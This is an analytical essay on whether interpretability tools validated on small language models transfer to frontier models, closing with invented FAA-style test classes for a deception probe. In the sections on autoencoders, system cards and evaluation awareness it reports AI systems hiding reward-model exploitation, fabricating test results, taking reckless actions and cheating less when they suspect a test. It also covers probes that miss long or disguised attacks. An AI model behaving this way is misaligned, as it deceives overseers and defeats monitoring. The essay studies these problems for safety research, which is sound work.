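This result is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting the best match across layers can remove a real trend, so models may still be converging overall. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the overall and neighbor-based scores differ in what they compare as well as in how large a region they cover. If only neighbor relations match across models, researchers have less reason to expect a direction in one model to have a simple counterpart in another.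 The successful transfers of steering vectors are better evidence for shared directions than any of these similarity scores.

An analog would probably resemble its frontier model more than an unrelated model would, because distillation trains it to imitate the larger model's answers. But two models can give the same answers by different means. The frontier model may also have gone through extensive reinforcement learning, which Park and colleagues found changes attention heads differently than distillation does.

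The analog may even lack the ability a researcher wants to study. The 1-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla was 1.4% of the full model's size, which is within the proposed range for an analog. But it could not match answers to letters, so nobody could have found the full model's circuit for doing so there. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that behaviors unique to frontier models might not appear in analogs and that research on transfer is at an early stage. They recommend continued testing, which is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that results transfer reliably.

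### Smooth scores and changing mechanisms

The second step in the argument relies on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, training data or computing power. A smooth curve can predict how well a larger model will perform without showing how the model will work internally. Tigges and colleagues saw one attention head in a Pythia model stop copying names while the model kept giving the right answers. Venkatesh reported an abrupt shift in circuits between sizes of Qwen2.5.

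Even if the effect of an intervention did change smoothly with size, researchers would have to measure it at several sizes to find the trend. A company that released one analog would let them measure it at only one size.

### Whether superposition gets better or worse with size

Through superposition, a model can represent more features than its activations have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up some of the others, which is called interference. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of two features stored in a single dimension. If both are rarely active, a nonlinear decoder can recover them almost perfectly, but a linear one leaves at least half of the variation in each unexplained. Most probes are linear, so superposition could limit what they can read.

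Upadhyay and colleagues expect superposition to ease as models grow. They cite experiments on toy models and Anthropic's 2023 work on sparse autoencoders. They say the Anthropic work found a near one-to-one match between features in models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters, but it studied a model with one layer and 512 neurons, so it can't establish that match. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, disagrees, writing that superposition "is hypothesized to be more severe in larger models". He suggests that larger models may store more features, but gives no measurement.

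*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) reports the most direct measurements, from four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model has an output matrix with one direction for every token in its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues treated the tokens as features and calculated how much their directions overlapped. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of values in each activation. At that rate, the typical overlap would fall from about 0.044 in the smallest Pythia model in the size comparison above, which has 512 values per activation, to 0.014 in one with 5,120.

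This supports the view that interference decreases as models get larger, but all the models still had far more tokens than dimensions. The measurement also can't show whether larger models learn more features, because the vocabulary stays about the same size however many concepts a model represents. And it covers only the output matrix, while probes and sparse autoencoders usually read activations in earlier layers.

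Both views could be right over different ranges. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained toy models to compress and reconstruct 10,000 artificial features, of which about 50 were active at a time. The narrowest models ignored many of the features. As the models got wider, they represented more features per dimension, until they had room for all 10,000. After that, each extra dimension reduced the number of features per dimension. The turning point grew roughly as

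m* ∝ E log(n / E)

where n is the total number of features and E is the average number active at once. Doubling E from 50 to 100 would raise the turning point by about 74%.

Nobody knows n or E for a frontier model, so the formula can't show which side of the turning point the model is on. Guo and colleagues also kept the number of features fixed, whereas a larger language model might learn new ones. Researchers therefore can't assume that a frontier model will be easier to read than its analog, or that a sparse autoencoder large enough for the analog will be large enough for the frontier model.

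### Small models as laboratory mice

People who defend research on small models sometimes compare them to laboratory mice. The medical researcher Judah Folkman discovered drugs that cured cancer in mice by stopping blood vessels from growing. When a reporter asked what this meant for cancer research, he claimed only that he could probably help mice. Doctors now treat millions of people with drugs based on the same idea, although many other treatments that work in mice fail in humans.

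A small model can be useful even if no finding about it transfers directly to a large one. Researchers can train a small network to compute a known logical formula, trace what it learned and check whether an interpretability method gives the right explanation. They can also discover how a method fails. For example, the compensating heads in GPT-2 small gave later researchers a reason to suspect the same problem in Chinchilla. Small models also need so little compute that researchers can repeat such an experiment hundreds of times.

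A method that fails on a small model may still work on a large one. Wu and Wei's probes needed far more labeled examples on the smallest model than on the largest, so a researcher who required every method to succeed on the smallest model first might have discarded them.

The comparison with mice is a good argument for studying small models, but it doesn't justify skipping tests on large ones. Drug developers use mice to decide what to try next, and regulators still expect trials in humans. A small analog of the frontier model would be better than GPT-2 small for developing methods, because it would share the frontier model's data and general architecture. The company that owns both models could also measure how often results from the analog hold in the frontier model.

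### Forecasting interpretability

Researchers can make a more careful argument from small models by measuring a property at several model sizes, fitting a curve and using it to predict the property's value in a larger model. They then train the larger model and check the prediction. The property can change with size, as long as it changes predictably.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tried this at Guide Labs, a company that develops models designed to be interpretable. Before the model predicts a token, a concept module divides its activation into three parts:

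activation = k + u + ε

Here k represents concepts from a library of more than 33,000 with human labels, u represents concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is whatever remains. Each part makes a separate contribution to the score of every possible next token, so researchers can calculate how much of a prediction came from the concepts:

concept share = (|contribution of k| + |contribution of u|) / (|contribution of k| + |contribution of u| + |contribution of ε|)

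If the contributions were 3, 4 and 1, the concept share would be 7/8, or 0.875. The share can be high even if people don't understand most of the prediction, because u counts toward it and has no human labels.

The team also measured how accurately the module detected labeled concepts, how much information k and u shared, and how well each concept's most strongly promoted tokens fit its label, which a language model rated from 1 to 5. All four properties improved with more compute. Larger models mainly improved concept detection and the separation between k and u, while more training data mainly improved the fit with the labels.

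Madsen and colleagues made two forecasts for Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. One used only the total amount of computing, C, and the other used the number of parameters, P, and training tokens, D, separately:

value = e ± A C^−β

value = e ± (A₁ P^−α + A₂ D^−β)

In both formulas, e is the level that the property would eventually approach, and the other constants come from the smaller models.

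| Property | Better value | Forecast from computing | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Information shared by k and u | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept share | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Fit between tokens and labels | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Three of the four properties came close to both forecasts. The agreement on concept detection is less impressive than it looks, because a forecast of almost no change would also have been accurate. The error was already only 0.0023 for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, according to an interactive chart in Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026).

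Two formulas forecast how much information k and u would share in Steerling-8B, and they missed in opposite directions. The actual value was better (lower) than the forecast based on compute, but about two and a half times the forecast based on parameters and tokens. The second formula was further off, even though it had fitted the smaller models much better, explaining 94% of the variation compared with 75%. Guide Labs mentions only the favorable miss in its summary. Aviation regulators would want an explanation for both.

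The errors may not be due to size alone, because the training data also changed. The smaller models were trained on web text, while Steerling-8B was also trained on synthetic text, code, mathematics and academic papers. This difference made the forecast a harder test.

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in showing that its approach works at scale, although the technical report includes the unfavorable result. The trends may not apply to ordinary models, because Guide Labs trained these models to have the properties it measured or, for the fit with labels, gave them labeled concepts that could encourage it. Steerling-8B is also small, with about 1/350 of Kimi K3's total parameters. It was unclear from the smaller models where some of the trends would level off. For the information shared by k and u, the forecast based on compute gave a 90% interval of 0 to about 3.7 for the eventual level,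 which includes values much worse than Steerling-8B's.

Researchers could make similar forecasts for tools used on ordinary models. Wu and Wei's formula for probes that detect false statements relates error to model size, but they fitted it to Qwen2.5 models, which use all their parameters for every token. Kimi K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the formula would predict an error of about 0.026 based on total parameters or 0.054 based on active ones. Researchers would have to train and test a probe on Kimi K3 to see whether either forecast is close.

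## What interpretability tools have been checked against on frontier models

Researchers could test a false-statement probe on Kimi K3 by writing a thousand statements, half of them true, and comparing the probe's scores with the correct answers. They can't do the same for a tool meant to detect whether the model believes it is being tested, because nobody can observe that belief directly. Benchmark labels describe only the conversation. If researchers ask the model, its answer may be untrue, and the question may lead it to consider the possibility for the first time.

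Many questions that matter for safety cannot be settled by reading the model's output, which is why they call for an interpretability tool. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence to check the tools' answers. They compare tools with each other, change the inputs in ways that should change the answer, intervene on the activations, plant a behavior to see whether a tool finds it, or look for the cause of a behavior in the training data. Anthropic has used all five approaches to check its natural language autoencoders.

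### How Anthropic trains the autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic trains the verbalizer together with its partner, the reconstructor, which turns an explanation back into an estimate ĥ of the original activation h. Training reduces the average squared error:

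L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The team measures success by variance explained, the same score Vitenko used. If always guessing the average activation gave an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error were 0.15, the variance explained would be 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7.

This objective does not reward explanations for being true, or even readable. In some early runs, the explanations became garbled while the variance explained kept rising. The team therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and began by training both copies on these summaries. After this step alone, the variance explained was about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for explanations that helped the reconstructor, with a penalty that helped keep the text readable. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

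The two copies could still have developed a private code inside ordinary-looking sentences. To test this, the team paraphrased the explanations, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of three models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Each verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it reads, which avoids the losses Vitenko found when a small model's verbalizer read larger models. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder explained the least variance but did best on four of five tests where the team knew what information the activations should contain. The three autoencoders had different training budgets, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of model size.

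Scores on the five tests generally rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder improved from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model given only the original text would probably do well on all five tests. They are therefore good evidence that the verbalizer recovers information about a text, but weak evidence that it can describe how the model interprets that text.

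### False details

Anyone who has the original text can check an explanation's claims about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary passages and had Haiku 4.5 extract and judge the claims. Many were false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation referred to a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention.

Most false claims were still related to the passage, and claims about its general theme were right more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were false. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as variance explained increased.

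These results support Anthropic's practice of looking for recurring themes, but they cover only claims about the text. Nobody has shown that the practice also works for claims about a model's beliefs or intentions. A verbalizer that makes the same mistake about a model's motives at ten neighboring tokens would also produce a recurring theme.

### Agreement between methods

In one test before the release of Opus 4.6, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflicting result. According to the autoencoder's explanations, the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on its own result.

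The team checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model processed the problem, and they influenced its answer more than the tool's result did. The two methods work differently, so they are unlikely to be wrong about the arithmetic in the same way.

The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model noticing the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. The graph supports their account of where the number came from but can't show whether this interpretation is correct. More generally, they found that sparse autoencoder features usually supported the explanations, but features tend to represent broad concepts while explanations contain specific claims. For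 example, if both indicate that a passage concerns deception, that doesn't establish who is deceiving whom.

### Inputs that should change the model's belief

Researchers can't observe whether a model believes it is being tested, but they can make the belief more or less likely and see whether a tool's readings change accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Opus 4.6. The tool's explanation of a single token can be up to about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a long conversation is impractical. Instead, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and counted the conversation as "aware" if any of the 50 explanations treated it as a test. A language model graded the explanations, and its grades matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of a sample of 186.

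The first check compared 16 evaluations with real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 internal coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own words.

They then used a steering vector to push the model toward or away from representing a test. The readings rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The readings fell or stayed the same each time, although several of the differences could be due to chance.

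These results are good evidence that the readings are related to evaluation awareness. But the realistic prompts also looked less like tests, so the verbalizer might have been responding to the style of the text rather than to a belief that the model was being tested. The steering experiment helps to rule this out because it keeps the prompt fixed. However, the researchers made the steering vector by comparing a prompt about testing with one that wasn't, so the verbalizer may have just described the vector they added.

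The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation had a 1% chance of mentioning a test, sampling 10 tokens would flag about 10% of conversations and sampling 50 would flag about 39%. The team therefore uses the figures to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is in a test.

In one evaluation, where the model has the opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, which provided something closer to a known answer to check the autoencoder against. The autoencoder flagged fewer of these conversations than simply reading the model's words did. The randomly chosen tokens often missed the short passage in which the model raised its suspicion, and even the explanations at tokens next to it did not mention a test. The autoencoder's failure to flag a conversation is therefore poor evidence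 that a model does not suspect a test.

### Interventions

If an explanation correctly describes something the model is using, researchers should be able to use an edited version to change the model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet for which Opus 4.6 had planned the rhyme "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, and had the reconstructor turn the original and edited explanations into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's activation at the end of the first line.

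This produced the intended change about half the time. At high enough strength, the model stopped using "rabbit", but some of the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, where the team used an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The tool for Opus 4.6 may have been reading the wrong layer, or the plan may have been spread over several tokens.

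Adding a direction for "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The team asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the explanation to say that even numbers would be penalized. The resulting vector made odd answers much more common than a random vector did, even though the edit changed only the description of the reward.

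This is better evidence that the model was using the information in the explanation. But the behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. A successful edit also supports only the part of an explanation that the researchers changed, so the rest could still be false.

### Causes in the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation where the model switched to Russian, the autoencoder's explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker long before the switch, and before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In conversations where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the explanations also referred repeatedly to that language before the switch,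 and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

This led the team to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but mistakenly left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. The model also kept answering 48 although its own calculations gave 24, and the autoencoder helped the team trace this problem to the training data too.

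Finding the malformed examples supports the explanations more strongly than agreement with another tool would, because the explanations led to a prediction that people could check outside the model. It doesn't prove that those examples caused the switching, and testing that would require retraining the model without them. The published cases are successes, so we can't tell from them how often an explanation leads researchers to look for something that isn't there. Only people with access to the training data can do this kind of check.

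### A model with planted misalignment

Researchers know the right answer for a planted behavior because they trained it into the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The earlier researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These included liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and hide that it was doing so.

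An investigating agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the cause of the strange behavior. The agent succeeded only if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models, so noticing the chocolate alone did not count.

| Agent's access to training data | Effect of the natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed |
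| All stages of training | More agents found the cause |
| Only the pretraining documents | No benefit, because a text search quickly found the fictional study |

A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any of these conditions. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the preferences. The researchers had trained both tools on general text without the invented documents, but the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the altered model, so it already contained what that model had learned about the study. It did not help agents find many more of the individual preferences.

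Success depended on which layer the autoencoder read. The successful one read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research on the same planted behavior had found a relevant feature. The output of autoencoders that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular preferences but never reward models. The team trained its autoencoders at that same two-thirds depth for its main tests on Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. An investigator who didn't know where to look and used that depth here would probably have missed the motive.

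The scoring may also have favored the new tool. Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports under rules from an earlier study, to which the team added credit for evidence from inside the model. The researchers checked the grader against 22 reports they had scored by hand. Adding the credit was reasonable because the old rules were written for evidence from training data, but it makes the results hard to compare with those of the earlier study.

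This test used a model altered to contain the problem, whereas a full-scale structural test of an aircraft loads the same design that will fly. The invented documents described the motive in words, which may have made it unusually easy for a verbalizer to express. A motive that developed by accident during reinforcement learning might be harder to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model might be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

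### The same Gemini model with longer inputs

Researchers do know the right answer to some questions about frontier models, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Even then, a tool that works well on one kind of input may not work well on another. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) describes probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

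The team trained most of its probes on short prompts. It then hid attacks at the beginning, middle or end of large amounts of code. Harmless prompts built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
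| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring window of 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. If each of an attack's 1,000 tokens scores 5 and each token of ordinary code scores −1, the attack averages 5 on its own. Among 899,000 tokens of code, the average falls to about −0.99, and the prompt looks harmless. An attention probe learns to give relevant tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of small weights on the code can still add up to more than the weight on the attack.

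Using only the highest-scoring tokens solves this problem, but one of the many tokens in a very long harmless prompt may score high by accident. The team's chosen design takes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and uses the highest result, so a brief attack can stand out but a single stray token has less influence. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better on long attacks but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

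The selected design also missed only 2.4% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, compared with 70.5% for the simple average. But it missed 42.5% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as part of a story. Sending a language model the roughly 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about reduced the overall error, although the uncertainty in this comparison was large. Google has since used the findings in probes that monitor Gemini in public use.

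Gemini had not changed between the tests on short and long prompts. The scores on short attacks were accurate, but a developer who relied on them for long prompts would have missed nearly every attack. The Google team could measure this failure because it knew which prompts contained attacks. Researchers also apply Anthropic's autoencoders to text unlike most of their training data, but without known answers to check the results against. About 95% of the training text resembled pretraining data, while safety researchers often use the autoencoders on long conversations in which a model writes code and uses tools.

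### Interpretability in Claude's system cards

Before releasing a model, Anthropic publishes a system card that reports its safety tests and now regularly includes interpretability analyses. Anthropic wrote in the Claude Mythos 5 card that the model sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive.

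Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the procedure in more detail. An investigator based on Claude used a natural language autoencoder to examine conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning. It looked for places where the model's activations seemed to differ from what the model wrote. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

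In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version "wins decisively" in its own runs, though it had no way to run code. The autoencoder's explanations described the claim as invented and the simulation as never run. The conversation shows that the claim was false, but the only evidence that the model represented it as false comes from the autoencoder. The verbalizer might instead have inferred from the activation that no simulation had taken place, even if the model had not registered its claim as a fabrication.

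The investigator searched for discrepancies in conversations selected for bad behavior, so its findings can't show how common these patterns are. A version of Claude was also involved at nearly every step, as the subject, the verbalizer, the investigator and the system that grouped the results. Human review should catch some of the mistakes these models share, but reviewers saw only what the earlier steps had found.

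Anthropic has sometimes trained its interpretability tools on an earlier version of a model than the one it releases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that they typically train autoencoders for frontier models on a version from before reinforcement learning or from early in it. The autoencoders seemed to work on related versions, but the team did not study this carefully. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a snapshot from partway through post-training.

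For Mythos 5.1, all the activations in the analysis came from an early snapshot, although most other tests in the card used the final model. The results are therefore direct evidence only about the earlier version. They may well hold for the final model, since probes and some steering vectors have kept working after post-training in smaller models. But reinforcement learning could have changed the behavior the investigator was looking for, and the card includes no measurement of how well the autoencoder worked on the final version.

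Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns in Mythos 5.1 indicated a significant misalignment concern. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to the interpretability results.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives four grounds for thinking that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One is the alignment assessment, which includes the interpretability work. The others are experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and an examination of the training that the models actually received. The report also lists a limitation of this argument, which is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

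The newest system card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. For this release, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed conversations from Anthropic's behavioral tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools' readings linked that awareness to a specific choice the model made.

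*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique by cheema (2026), a member of the forum LessWrong, reports that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The increase may be real, but without known answers for any of the four models, it is hard to rule out that the tool detects evaluation awareness more readily in some of them.

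The critique's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. The company's other safety results could be too favorable if Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, but even a rate of 43% would matter much less if its behavior stays the same.

An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task on which it often cheated, then added a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark that measures behavior. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The figures are tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison. It also doesn't show what Fable 5.2 believed before it read the extra line. But it measures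 a change in behavior directly, without relying on an interpretability tool whose readings nobody can fully check.

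## What evidence would justify relying on a method in a new model

The FAA decides how much testing a new structure needs by comparing it with structures that engineers have already tested. A developer could compare AI models the same way. The following case and its numbers are invented.

A company has trained a probe for deception on a dense model with 8 billion parameters, meaning that the model uses all its parameters for every token. The training examples are 2,000 short conversations, and in half of them the model was instructed to lie. On new conversations of the same kind, the probe catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers.

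The company now wants to use the probe on a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. It trained this model heavily with reinforcement learning on coding and office work. Each time the model finishes a task and reports to the user, the probe would read its activations. Human reviewers would see only the reports the probe flags.

### Comparing the two models

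The FAA lists the accuracy of the analysis first, then eight points of comparison. Some have close counterparts in AI models, and others have loose ones or none.

| FAA's point | Nearest counterpart | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and conservatism of the analysis | Share of lies missed and of honest reports flagged | Known only for the small model |
| External loads | Inputs | Short chats before, long sessions with tools now |
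| Internal loads | Activations | Different lengths in the two models |
| Design concepts | Architecture | Dense before, mixture of experts now |
| Material properties | Training (loose) | Much more reinforcement learning |
| Test experience | Earlier tests with known answers | Only lies that the instructions requested |
| Deflections | Response to steering (loose) | Not measured |
| Permanent deformation | None | |
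| Extent of extrapolation | No single measure | Larger model, longer inputs, different lies |

A strength formula is conservative if it underestimates what a part can withstand. Similarly, a deception probe is conservative if its alarm threshold is low enough to flag doubtful cases, which also causes more false alarms. A threshold that is conservative in one model may not be in another, because the probe's scores could all be lower there.

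The small model's test conversations had at most 2,000 tokens, while a working session could have 500,000. Google's simplest probe for cyberattacks missed nearly every attack hidden in a very long input, so a company using its own probe on the large model would have to test it at full length. Although the company can't compare the two models' activations number by number, it can check whether the large model's activations during real work resemble those in the tests. If they differ greatly, good test scores are weak evidence about real sessions.

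Engineers can measure the strength of a small sample of material and use the result to calculate the strength of a wing. Researchers can't make a comparable measurement on a small piece of a network to predict how the whole model will behave. The nearest counterpart to the material is the model's training, because a model's behavior depends on how it was trained, as a composite's strength depends on how it was made.

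The company could imitate a wing deflection test by steering the model along the probe's direction and checking whether its behavior changes as much as predicted. The analogy is loose because a wing bends under loads it meets in flight, whereas researchers impose the steering. A heavy load can also bend a wing permanently, but a conversation doesn't change the model's parameters.

Engineers can express how far they are extrapolating as a number, such as a stress 10% above the highest one tested. The new model has 125 times as many total parameters as the old one and 4 times as many active ones, and its inputs can be 250 times as long. But the biggest change may be from lies that someone requested to lies that the model tells for its own reasons, and nobody has a scale for measuring that change.

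The FAA also considers what would happen if the structure failed. If reviewers checked a random sample of all reports and used the probe only to choose a few more, they might still catch a lie that the probe missed. In the invented case, nobody would check a report unless the probe flagged it, so the company needs stronger evidence.

### Tests for each class

The trillion-parameter model is "new" by the FAA's definition. Its architecture and training both differ significantly from the small model's, and the earlier tests do not support a prediction of how well the probe will work on it. Any one of these reasons would be enough. The FAA's classes could translate into tests like these:

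| Class | Example | Tests on the target |
|---|---|---|
| New | The trillion-parameter model | A new probe, tested on several kinds of lie, disguised lies and full-length sessions; interventions; deception planted in a copy of the model |
| Similar new | A dense model with 14 billion parameters from the small model's family, with similar training | A new probe and a new search for the best layer; some of the original tests; full tests of anything that has changed |
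| Derivative | The small model after a short round of fine-tuning | The old probe; a comparison of activations on a fixed set of texts; a short test with known answers |

The company could test the probe on the new model in stages, working upward as engineers do with composites. It would start with short lies that the model is instructed to tell, move on to other kinds of lie and then to full working sessions, and finish with a copy of the model trained to deceive. Before each stage, it would write down the score it expects. If the actual score is very different, the company would have to find out why. This applies even to a surprisingly high score, because the probe might be responding to something about how the company wrote the tests.

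Interventions are harder to interpret in this model than in a dense one. Barez and colleagues point out that replacing an activation can change which experts the router selects in later layers. If the company removes the probe's direction and the model stops lying, the cause could be the missing information or the different experts. Repeating the test while keeping the original expert selections fixed would help separate the two.

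The number of test cases limits how strong a claim the company can make. If the probe catches all of n randomly chosen lies, the company can be 95% confident that it catches at least a share p of such lies, provided that

pⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that a probe catches at least 90% of lies takes a test of 29 lies with no misses. Showing that it catches at least 99% takes 299 lies with no misses, or 473 with one miss. The B-basis and A-basis strengths of a composite use the same 90% and 99% thresholds, also with 95% confidence. A probe that actually catches 95% of lies would pass the 29-lie test only 23% of the time, so in practice the company would use a larger sample and allow some misses.

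The calculation assumes that the test lies are a random sample of the lies the probe will be used to detect. Researchers have no such sample for strategic deception. Detecting all 299 requested lies would therefore be strong evidence that the probe detects requested lies, but much weaker evidence that it detects other kinds.

The company would also have to keep testing after release. Barez and colleagues warn that interpretability tools can fail silently, since a steering vector that stops working doesn't produce an error message. A probe that no longer detects lies would flag fewer reports, which could be mistaken for the model lying less. Reviewers would have to check some of the unflagged reports to tell the difference.

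### A minor update

Suppose the company has fitted and tested a probe on the trillion-parameter model, then fine-tunes the model briefly to improve the layout of its reports. The architecture is the same and the training has barely changed, so the updated model is a derivative of the tested one. The company can keep the probe, compare activations before and after the update on a few thousand fixed texts, and repeat a short test with known answers to check the probe's threshold.

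This is stricter than the FAA's approach to derivative structures, for which the original tests may be enough. But the company already has the labeled conversations, so repeating the test would take little work. The probe would probably pass, because the probes for harmful requests that Tsatsos studied lost little accuracy even after distillation, which changed the models far more.

The kind of training in an update matters as well as its size. If the new training rewarded the model for reports that users like, it could have made the model more likely to hide its mistakes, even if activations on ordinary texts stayed almost the same. The company would then need new tests of deception. It would also need them if it had used the probe's scores as part of the reward, because the model might have learned to lie in ways the probe doesn't detect.

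Version numbers don't show which class a model belongs in. Moonshot AI changed both the attention and the training in K3.1 Pro, although the name suggests a small revision of K3. A probe fitted to K3 would need at least the tests for a "similar new" model before being used on K3.1 Pro.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose each of five updates rotates the direction that separates lies from honest reports by 10 degrees, always the same way. After one update, the old probe keeps about 98% of the separation (cos 10°). After five, it keeps only 64% (cos 50°), although each version closely resembles the one before. The company should therefore compare each new version with the last one on which it fully tested the probe.

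### Proposed standards for interpretability evidence

The probe might score well by detecting the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself, because every lie in the invented training set follows such an instruction. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in translation, using hypothetical training data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word could represent either property, and only new cases, such as a man who isn't a doctor, can show which. The company could likewise test its probe on lies that nobody requested and on requests to lie that the model refused.

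Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. They rate probing as reproducible but give it only a "maybe" on the other two. They discuss reproducibility in terms of repeated runs and unfamiliar inputs, so a probe could meet all three standards on a small model without being tested on a large one.

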